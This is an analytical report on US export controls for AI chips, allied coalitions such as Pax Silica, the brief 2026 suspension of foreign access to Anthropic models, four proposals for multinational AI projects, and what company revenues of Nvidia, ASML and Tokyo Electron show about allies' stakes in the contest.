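BIS made the fullest attempt to write American alliances into chip law in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered advanced chips and model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Companies would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exemptions and limits that depended on the country's tier.

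| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost no limit | No licence for companies based there |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country | Licence needed |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost always refused | Refused |

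Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million by the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. A country could double this cap by signing a technology security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count toward the cap. Large cloud companies could apply for permission to build beyond the caps, but American companies each had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

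The control on weights applied to closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is below that threshold, so the rule might not have covered OpenAI's best model of August 2025. For larger models, the rule would have let companies in the top tier hold working copies, but it did not require any American developer to provide them.

American companies and several allies argued that the AI Diffusion Rule would make the United States less competitive, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. The rule also put ten European Union members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one, although goods move freely between them. Trump's officials called the rule burdensome and dropped it in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply, Kharon reported.

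BIS then took eighteen months to publish the replacement it had promised. When it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also removed the exemption for allied companies, the allowance for small orders and the authorisation for foreign data centres, according to Holland & Knight. The rescission also ended the caps, which benefited India and Poland. Japan and Germany lost little, because they can still buy advanced chips without a licence.

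### Data centres in the Gulf

Two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a data centre campus meant to reach five gigawatts. Under a preliminary agreement, the United Arab Emirates could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth, and American companies operating in the country the rest. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined G42 in building the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

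If all 500,000 chips were B200s, their total processing performance (TPP) would be 18 billion, about 23 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the Emirates over three years. G42's share alone would be more than four times that cap. Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

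These are hosting agreements. American companies keep their model weights and run most of the machines, while the host supplies land, electricity and money. Letting G42 have its own chips is a bigger concession, because it can train its own models on them. The US government still doesn't fully trust the arrangement, since the November 2026 licence requirements also cover the Emirates.

The Gulf deals should appeal to officials who define winning as market share, but they are harder to justify for anyone who wants democracies to control the strongest AI, because an absolute monarchy would host so much of it. Supporters usually answer that the Gulf has money and electricity, and that China would otherwise build there. It's hard to say how much China could have built, since Huawei has so few chips to export.

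### The export programme

Trump signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. Under the resulting American AI Exports Program, companies form groups that offer foreign buyers a package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies (Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026). Groups that the Commerce Department selects get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal financing, and American officials present their packages to foreign governments.

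The department received 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* stresses that selection brings government support but no export contract. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a specific foreign deal, and these applicants need to supply only the parts the buyer wants.

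It is too early to count sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Microsoft, for example, needs little official help to reach the Japanese government. The programme would achieve more if it won customers who were about to choose Huawei, or who could not afford American equipment without a loan. Faster licences matter most in countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia, where BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to local companies in the same week that the department announced the 33 groups.

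A full package also makes a customer more dependent. A ministry that buys its chips, model, security software and applications from one American group will find it hard to replace any of them if Washington changes the terms. The route for single deals is better for an ally that wants to buy American chips but use its own model.

The administration may go further by naming more than 25 "AI national champions", probably including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them win foreign customers. The Chinese outlet IT之家 described the plan in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

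### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the State Department's coalition for protecting the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. It began in December 2025 with eleven countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. By summer it had 24, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The members include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, which make essential parts of an AI chip, but also Costa Rica and Kazakhstan. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported in June that 35 countries had signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity.

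Critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and note that it excludes Canada and Mexico. Bean accepts much of this but still considers the group the best placed of its kind.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies", meaning those whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The term includes the means of making them. The signatories also want to protect "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, power and data networks. They plan to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on policy, adoption, supply chains, logistics hubs and security.

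The declaration commits nobody to spend money, refuse a sale or share a model. Its preamble refers to "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the rest of the text does not specify who would get access to what. The other nine signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, where ASML, Zeiss and TSMC are based, did not sign. They may join later, but for now the agreement on protecting the means of making chips does not include the countries with the most important ones.

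Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, and raises the question of how Washington will finance and monitor them. At an assumed price of $100,000 per chip, the fund would buy 2,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors.

The best argument for such a coalition is scale. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says that China has a protected home market and enormous factories, and that no Western country has enough customers to support competing producers of everything from magnets to robots. The United States and its partners could match China only by pooling demand. Members would have to promise to buy from each other, or adopt security standards that keep out Chinese equipment even when it is cheaper. Pax Silica has not asked its members to do either.

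Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" the day after the US and nine allies signed an AI supply chain pact (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

### Who can use the restricted models

In June 2026 America's allies learned how easily they could lose access to a frontier model. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by switching both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and can be used to find software flaws. Officials apparently feared that someone had found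 a way to make Fable do the same.

The order treated British and Chinese users alike. On 26 June the government let a list of more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees no longer needed a licence, but companies not on the list still did, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

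Fable 5 then became publicly available again. Anthropic also went ahead with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. It planned to add 150 organisations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report. In early July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, but it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work.

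Neither company seems to have published a list of its foreign users. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have said which foreign governments or companies, if any, may use GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities for their own defence. Allies can therefore see that some foreigners get access, but not how to qualify for it themselves. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls so that nobody imposes them from outside.

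The suspension lasted only 18 days, it hurt American customers too, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Even so, Rhodium Group says the suspension caused a backlash among middle powers and made open-weight models more attractive, since nobody can revoke access to a model that runs on the user's own machines. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an order meant to keep a capability away from China may have sent some customers to Chinese developers.

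### Four designs for sharing more

Several proposals call for deeper cooperation. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want middle-sized countries to build a frontier model without either superpower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would include China.

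| Design | Members | What they contribute | Where the weights are | Who decides | Access and gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States, allied democracies and leading companies | Money, chips, staff, electricity | In the United States, under American guard | Washington, after consulting the others | Washington first, then allies; companies can profit |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle-sized AI countries; no fixed list | Money, compute, staff, data | Probably at a few shared sites in member countries | Appointed managers under member oversight; no voting rule yet | Members, through licences that may reflect what each paid |
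| Amodei | Democracies, with more joining over time | Control of the supply chain, political support | Not stated | Not stated | Military superiority for the coalition; wider benefits for its supporters |
| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | A leading laboratory each, state money | Presumably in both countries | Not stated | A version each, and equal compute for running models |

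#### An American project with allied members

Belfield starts with the cost of training. He expects that by 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power. Few companies or countries could pay for that alone. Allies could share the cost, and some have things money can't quickly buy, such as Dutch lithography machines, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada and Scandinavia.

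He bases his proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, which gave three tiers of foreign partners different amounts of technology and work depending on what they paid. The AI partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of chips in advance. It would build one cluster, train one model and give members access, and it would expand only if that went well. Eventually it might absorb the remaining private and national projects.

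Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and a purely American government one. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He argues that it would help keep the peace because China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack if the project's members had to agree to one, or would at least find out about it.

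That reassurance is weaker than it looks, because Belfield doesn't expect the allies to vote. He considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, and thinks all three risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. So Washington would make the decisions, and the allies helping to pay for and build the system would have little power over it beyond complaining or leaving.

An ally's departure would also hurt the United States less once the cluster had been built. Turkey helped to pay for the F-35 and made parts for it, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, and it never took delivery of its aircraft. An ally that left an AI project could take home its researchers and perhaps stop future deliveries of chipmaking machines, but the model weights would stay in the United States.

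Belfield keeps them there mainly because of the risk of leaks. Klaus Fuchs is the example that worries people most, though Belfield points out that several Americans also spied on the bomb project. The security he has in mind would include intrusive vetting, windowless offices and bans on personal devices. Many AI researchers would probably hate it, and some would leave.

Companies might be an even harder problem than allies. Belfield wants them as partners because buying them would cost trillions of dollars, and because a large part of the American stock market depends on their expected AI profits. They might well join the pilot, since it would bring a big order and faster permits. The later stages are less attractive because chip makers might sell the best chips only to the project, leaving companies outside it behind. When the government was choosing which American organisations could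 use Mythos, Sam Altman of OpenAI objected to "the government picking the customers", as Reuters reported. A joint project would need a much more detailed list of approved users.

#### A project without the United States

Belfield thinks that if Washington excluded its allies, they could threaten to build their own system, although he regards this as their second choice. Abecassis and colleagues consider it the first choice, arguing that a country that buys American or Chinese AI becomes dependent, a country that avoids it becomes weak, and only a shared project prevents both. Their main cost estimates, in billions of dollars, are below.

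| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The figures assume that past growth continues, at 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. The memo warns that this method is unreliable, and the figures could easily be too low. Amodei had expected training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A laboratory also goes through several runs and many failed experiments for each model it releases.

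Compute is a bigger obstacle than money. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States, according to the data in the memo. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year and methods spread equally fast, the G7 group is almost 13 months behind the United States, even with every member's chips pooled, and China is about seven months behind. The partnership would have needed about 310,000 H100s, four times what those countries had, to be only six months behind.

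New European data centres would help. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one site could repeat GPT-5's training in 15 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how much computation it took. But if the computation used in leading training runs grows fourfold a year, matching one from August 2027 would take a single site eight months, or all five together seven weeks. The partnership could therefore probably train a respectable model, but while doing so it could not run nearly as many experiments as the American companies.

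Abecassis and colleagues reply that the project needn't match American spending. It could bet on better methods, as DeepSeek did, and on making AI reliable enough for hospitals and governments. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes foreigners who already work for American companies, so it shows how many people the project could try to recruit, not how many would come.

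The partnership would also be only partly independent because, as the memo acknowledges in its notes, it would run on American chips. Washington could slow the partnership by delaying those chips, though it would have to consider that the Dutch might withhold ASML's machines in return.

#### Amodei's coalition

Amodei proposes a strategy but no institution to carry it out. Democracies would secure the supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its other benefits to more and more countries in exchange for support. He hopes that even the adversaries would eventually prefer to accept the offer.

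Amodei doesn't say who would hold the weights or how coalition members would vote. The companies with frontier models are American, so by default they would keep the models and allies would get access. Rhodium Group thinks much American policy wrongly assumes that governments will readily give up sovereignty for technology the United States controls, and this criticism applies to Amodei's offer too. The offer would be more convincing if members received something they could keep, such as chips or weights, because a democracy that depends on a revocable service isn't really an equal partner.

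#### A laboratory shared with China

Goldstein and Salib would extend sharing to China itself. A model costs almost nothing to copy, so if both countries always had the same one, neither could use it to dominate the other. A promise to share would not be credible, because either side could keep its best model secret. They therefore propose merging a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one and funding the merged laboratory well enough that no competitor could beat it. It would produce one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

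The two countries would also have to split the compute for running AI roughly equally. According to Foreign Affairs, American firms have 70% of AI compute and Chinese firms have 10%. Equal shares would be 40% each, so the American side would give up more than two-fifths of its compute unless China could build enough new capacity to catch up.

The plan also doesn't fully solve the problem of secret laboratories. Each country could learn everything the joint laboratory knew, add its own secret work and get slightly ahead. The joint laboratory would stay ahead only if both governments could detect large private or military training runs. If they could do that, a simpler agreement to limit such runs might also be possible. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

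This design does not include American allies. Both superpowers would have the same best model, and allies such as Japan and the Netherlands would have to buy access from one of them.

### How one ally might choose

Consider an invented ally with an economy of $1 trillion, a little smaller than that of the Netherlands. Suppose that a frontier model is worth $20 billion a year to it, and that it loses a fixed share d of this value for each month its model is behind the frontier. Its yearly net gain is

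20 × (1 − d × L) × (1 − p) − C

in billions of dollars, where L is the lag in months, p is the share of the year it expects to spend without access and C is the yearly cost. The assumptions for its three options are:

- buying access, with a lag of two months because the newest models reach foreigners late, at a cost of $3 billion
- joining an American project, with a lag of one month, at a cost of $5 billion
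- building with others, with a lag of 12 months, at a cost of $4 billion and with no risk of losing access.

The last cost is roughly what each of seven equal members would pay if the group bought one leading cluster and one training run a year at the 2028 prices above. The first two rows assume that a buyer loses 5% of the year, because the June suspension lasted 18 days, and that a member of the American project loses 1%. "Slow" means that each month of lag reduces the value by 2%, and "fast" means 8%.

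| Situation | Buy | Join | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow; 5% of the year lost when buying, 1% when joining | **15.2** | 14.4 | 11.2 |
| Fast; the same losses | 13.0 | **13.2** | −3.2 |
| Slow; 30% lost when buying, 5% when joining | 10.4 | **13.6** | 11.2 |
| Slow; 30% lost either way | 10.4 | 8.7 | **11.2** |

An interruption like the one in June is not enough to justify building a rival system. In the slow case, the ally would have to expect to lose access for about 95 days a year before building made more sense than buying. But the calculation understates the danger of a badly timed interruption. Losing a security model for three days during a cyberattack could do more damage than losing it for a month in peacetime, and a government may spend a lot to prevent anyone from being able to threaten it with such a loss.

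Joining is best when membership protects the ally from being cut off. If Washington could cut off a member as easily as a customer, the ally would be paying an extra $2 billion a year only to reduce its lag by one month. Its negotiators should therefore prioritize a copy of the weights on their own soil, or a legal right to the next model, over a seat on the board.

If AI improves fast, a model a year behind the frontier is worth almost nothing, so the ally can't escape dependence by building one. This is a problem for Abecassis and colleagues, who want the partnership because they expect AI to transform the economy. If progress is that fast, their plan works only if the project gets much closer to the frontier than one would expect from its compute.

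A fourth option, adapting a free Chinese open-weight model, beats the other three in the slow case. If the model were eight months behind and cost $1 billion a year to adapt, the net gain would be $15.8 billion in the slow case but only $6.2 billion in the fast case. An ally may refuse to use a Chinese model for its army or tax office, and Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. But as long as such models are available, they limit what American companies can charge and what Washington can demand.

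Allies may also want to build a model together as a backup. An ally that buys access to American models and keeps an open model ready would fall back a few months in capability if it lost that access, rather than lose the whole service. A jointly built model could be the backup for allies that don't trust a Chinese one. It would not have to reach the frontier, so it could cost much less than the project in the Oxford memo.

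Allies differ in bargaining power. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply things that an American project needs, so they could ask for model weights or a share in decisions. Portugal or New Zealand would mostly have to accept the terms they were offered. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace it. These three are therefore the least believable when they threaten to build a system without the Americans, although an allied project without the three would have no way to make its own chips.

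## Company accounts: what foreign revenues do to the contest

Allies give up substantial revenue when they stop selling to China, and earn a lot by supplying American data centres. Company accounts are the best evidence of both amounts, because listed companies can get into legal trouble for misstating their sales. The accounts are less useful on AI itself, because few companies report it separately and the laboratories that train frontier models publish much less than their chip suppliers.

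### Sales, and how much comes from China

Nvidia no longer counts on revenue from China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Sales of licensed chips to Chinese buyers brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total. The company expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

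Makers of chipmaking tools still earn a much larger share of their income there.

| Company | Period | Sales | Share from China | Closest figure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (United States) | Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | About 2%, counting licensed data-centre chips only | 93% from data centres |
| Lam Research (United States) | Quarter to September 2026 | $8.3 billion | 35% | None |
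| ASML (Netherlands) | Quarter to September 2026 | €11.7 billion | 23% of equipment sales | 49% of equipment sales from EUV machines |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Year to March 2026 | ¥2,444 billion | 34% | Nearly 40% from tools for advanced chips, by the company's own forecast |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 2024 | $90 billion | 11% | 51% from high-performance computing |

The ASML figures come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and the Lam figures come from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Tokyo Electron's sales come from Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), a research note the company requested. Its forecast for advanced chips comes from TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). TSMC's row uses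 its 2024 accounts, so it excludes most of the recent boom.

"Share from China" means different things in different rows. ASML records where it ships a machine, so one that goes to a South Korean company's memory factory in China counts as a Chinese sale. TSMC goes by the customer's headquarters, so a chip it makes for Nvidia counts as American even if it ends up in a Malaysian data centre. The AI column is even less precise, because TSMC's high-performance computing category includes ordinary computer processors, and EUV machines also make chips for phones.

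The South Korean memory makers are hard to fit into the table. Samsung's group accounts include phones and televisions, so its total revenue is a poor guide to its AI business. SK Hynix is more focused on memory, and high memory prices have made it very profitable. It plans to return about $75 billion to shareholders, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). That is ten times the full-year operating profit Tokyo Electron expects.

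### What an ally would lose by leaving the Chinese market

When Washington asks the Dutch or Japanese government to cut off Chinese customers, the sales at stake are a rough measure of what agreeing would cost. That cost has fallen for ASML. Chinese customers bought about 40% of its equipment in 2024, and the company expects them to buy about 20% in 2026.

Press reports differ on what the 20% refers to. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) gives it as a share of machine sales. International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) gives it as a share of total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades. Machines made up about 72% of ASML's revenue in the third quarter. If that holds for the year, China accounts for €6.4 billion on the first reading and €8.9 billion on the second.

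The table compares ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales in China with one year of each company's growth. It uses the midpoint of ASML's forecast for 2026 and the full-year Tokyo Electron forecast reported in dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026).

| | ASML, 2026 (€ billion) | Tokyo Electron, year to March 2027 (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the previous year | 32.7 | 2,444 |
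| Forecast sales | 44.5 | 3,700 |
| Growth | 11.8 | 1,256 |
| Sales to China | 6.4 to 8.9 | 833 in the previous year |

At both companies, one year's growth is larger than the whole Chinese business. Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales brought in about ¥377 billion of gross profit in the year to March 2026, if they earned its average margin of 45.3%. The company expects its operating profit to rise by about ¥544 billion this year. On that forecast, if it lost every Chinese customer and cut no other costs, its operating profit would still rise by about ¥167 billion.

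That cushion may be smaller than it looks, because some of the growth could come from China. For Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales to stay flat this year, China's share of its total sales would have to fall from 34% to 22.5%. If the share falls only to 30%, Chinese sales will be ¥1,110 billion, and losing them would cost about ¥503 billion, nearly the entire rise in profit. The share has fallen before, dropping 8.4 points in a single quarter to 34.3% in early 2025, according to the call transcript in AllMind AI's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

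Growth elsewhere makes a blockade affordable, but it doesn't make it free, because shareholders would rather have both. The real loss depends on whether another customer would take the machines that China can't have. If V is the value of Chinese sales, m the profit margin on them and q the share that the company can sell elsewhere, the yearly loss is

V × m × (1 − q)

With €6.4 billion of sales and an expected gross margin of 56%, ASML would lose €3.6 billion in gross profit if nobody else bought the machines and €1.8 billion if other customers bought half of them. ASML expects demand to exceed its output in both 2027 and 2028, so other customers would buy some. But they would probably buy far fewer than all of them, because these are DUV machines and ASML can't quickly turn a DUV production line into an EUV one.

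The Chinese market may also shrink regardless of what allied governments decide. The combined China sales of five large Japanese chip-equipment makers fell by 12% in the year to March 2026 as Chinese factories bought more local equipment, according to *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026). A government can take this as a reason to join the blockade, since its firms will lose those sales anyway, but a company can just as reasonably decide to sell as much as possible while it can.

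ASML's managers don't seem very worried about being replaced by Chinese rivals. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, said in October that a cut-off would give China "a lot more motivation" to build its own lithography machines, but that it had a very long way to go. This weakens the argument that restrictions would soon create a serious competitor, at least in lithography. Japanese firms sell types of equipment that are easier to copy, and some depend heavily on China. SCREEN Holdings, which makes wafer-cleaning machines, got 40% of its sales from China in the first half of the year to March 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

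Sales to China would also support ASML's revenue if American companies cut their spending on data centres. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, expects Chinese demand to stay strong in 2027 and beyond because it comes from mainstream chips and memory. A blockade would therefore cost an ally most in the years when AI spending falls. The 2026 accounts can't show how much, because they cover a boom in that spending.

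Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, got 35% of its revenue from China in the quarter to September, a larger share than ASML did. That was down from 43% a year earlier, and Lam says American licensing rules have already reduced its Chinese sales. Even so, a Dutch minister told that ASML must give up more business in China could ask why Lam still does so much there. Europeans had a similar complaint about CoCom, the Cold War export-control regime.

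### One AI server, followed to its suppliers

In a hypothetical example, an AI server costs its buyer $400,000, of which $320,000 goes to Nvidia and $80,000 to the makers of the other parts and the firm that assembles the server. At last quarter's gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia would keep about $239,000 and spend about $81,000 on making its part of the server. Nvidia doesn't publish how much of that cost goes to each supplier, so the table uses an assumed split of 40% to memory makers, 35% to TSMC and 25% to everyone else.

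| Who receives the money | Where they are based | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, after production costs | United States | $239,000 |
| Memory makers | Mostly South Korea, partly the United States | $32,000 |
| TSMC | Taiwan | $28,000 |
| Nvidia's other suppliers | Taiwan, Japan and elsewhere | $20,000 |
| Makers of the rest of the server | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere | $80,000 |

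Only the split between Nvidia and its production costs comes from actual accounts, but it is enough to show that an American company keeps most of the money. At last quarter's ratios, Nvidia would spend about $25,000 of its $239,000 on research, staff and other operating expenses, leaving $214,000 in operating profit.

ASML and Tokyo Electron don't appear in the table because chip makers paid for their machines before anyone built the server. If the memory makers and TSMC spent a third of their combined $60,000 on equipment, and ASML got a fifth of that, it would receive $4,000, or about 1% of the server's price. Some of this would go on to Zeiss in Germany for mirrors. Being irreplaceable gives the Dutch company bargaining power, but it doesn't guarantee a large share of the income.

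The suppliers' share is growing, though. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter. At the midpoint, production costs for the same server would rise from $81,000 to $91,000. For the whole company, they would rise from about $29 billion to $37 billion a quarter, using up more than half of the extra revenue.

Higher memory prices are a likely cause. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because it signed multiyear contracts for memory. SK Hynix and Samsung will probably gain the most, although Micron in the United States will also benefit.

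### A stake in American spending

The United States accounted for 13% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter, compared with 32% for Taiwan and 31% for South Korea. These shares understate ASML's dependence on American customers, because Taiwanese and South Korean factories buy its machines partly to fill orders from Nvidia and other American chip designers, and American companies buy many of the finished chips for their data centres.

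Those orders extend years ahead. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments equals more than three years of its production costs at the current rate, with $203 billion falling in its next financial year. Tokyo Electron's sales rose 41% in the six months to September, largely because of demand for AI servers. Allied governments that want these companies to keep growing have good reason to hope American AI firms do well.

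Asian chip and equipment makers would also suffer if the AI boom ended. On 30 October 2026, after Alphabet, Intel and Amazon had fallen overnight over worries about AI spending, shares in SK Hynix, TSMC and Japan's Advantest came under pressure. Tokyo Electron's shares closed 5% lower, shortly before it announced a higher profit forecast. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but the connection is what one would expect from the companies' accounts.

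This stake may not make allies loyal to an American victory. ASML would earn just as much from a new chip factory whether the factory's best customer were American, French or South Korean. It has also invested in Mistral, a French AI company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. A higher valuation of that investment added about €510 million to ASML's third-quarter profit, a tenth of the total. Some of the money American data centres pay allied suppliers can therefore help fund an allied alternative to American models.

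An allied supplier that benefits from high AI spending can also sell to China. It would lose by joining a blockade unless it thought the United States would otherwise stop buying from it, or China would eventually replace it. Washington can threaten to cut off purchases, but the threat is not very convincing while American companies are waiting for more memory and machines.

### How revenue pays for the next model

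A laboratory uses part of its revenue to run the models its customers already use. What remains, together with new money from investors, can pay for training the next one. Let R be yearly revenue, m the share left after the cost of serving customers, K new investment and F the laboratory's other costs. Its training budget is

R × m + K − F

A hypothetical AI lab has $40 billion of revenue and keeps half of it after paying to serve its customers. It also raises $20 billion from investors and has $10 billion of other costs, which leaves $30 billion for training and research. If 40% of its revenue came from abroad and it lost all of that, this budget would fall by $8 billion, more than the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues expect one leading training run to cost in 2028.

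If the effective compute behind the best models grows twelvefold a year, cutting a laboratory's compute in proportion would set it back by about a month and a half:

12 × ln(30/22) / ln 12 ≈ 1.5 months

Investors would probably make this worse. They fund a laboratory because they expect its revenue to grow, so they might also cut their investment by 40%. The budget would then fall to $14 billion, and the setback would grow to nearly four months. Foreign customers can therefore matter more to a laboratory's position at the frontier than you would expect from their share of its sales.

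This is hard to apply to actual American laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic usually give their revenue as an unaudited annualised run rate, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and they rarely break it down by country. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, but use is a poor measure of revenue because a student in India can use Claude for free while an American bank may pay millions.

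Google can also fund AI with foreign revenue from its other businesses. Its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising and roughly half of its total revenue outside the United States. A German shop that buys search advertisements helps pay for Google's Gemini models even if it never uses one. An ally that wanted to pressure Google could threaten its advertising business as well as its AI sales.

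The leading Chinese laboratories earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and some depend mostly on foreign customers. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes models and consumer apps, reportedly earns about 70% of its revenue abroad, so governments outside China could seriously damage it by keeping it out of their markets. Alibaba, by contrast, can support its laboratory for years with income from its online shops.

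A model's popularity abroad does not always bring its developer revenue. A company that downloads Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and runs it on its own machines does not have to pay Alibaba. If the company would otherwise have paid OpenAI, OpenAI loses revenue and Alibaba gains none. Downloads of Chinese models may therefore weaken American laboratories' finances more than they strengthen those of Chinese laboratories.

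Paying customers would be worth more to the Chinese companies. If American laboratories earned 100 units and Chinese laboratories 10, and customers worth 10 units switched to the Chinese side, the ratio of American to Chinese revenue would fall from 10 to 4.5. If each side's compute were proportional to its revenue, the Chinese lag would shrink from about 11 months to about 7.

In practice, the shift would be much smaller because export controls limit how freely Chinese laboratories can spend their revenue on compute. Foreign customers therefore matter less to these laboratories than they would if Washington loosened the controls.

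### Whether allied profits count against an American win

Allied firms don't currently take most of the profit. Nvidia's operating profit last quarter was $77.5 billion, more than 13 times ASML's. Nvidia earns as much in nine days as Tokyo Electron expects to earn in a year. Memory makers are the main exception, and their gains depend on a shortage that may not last.

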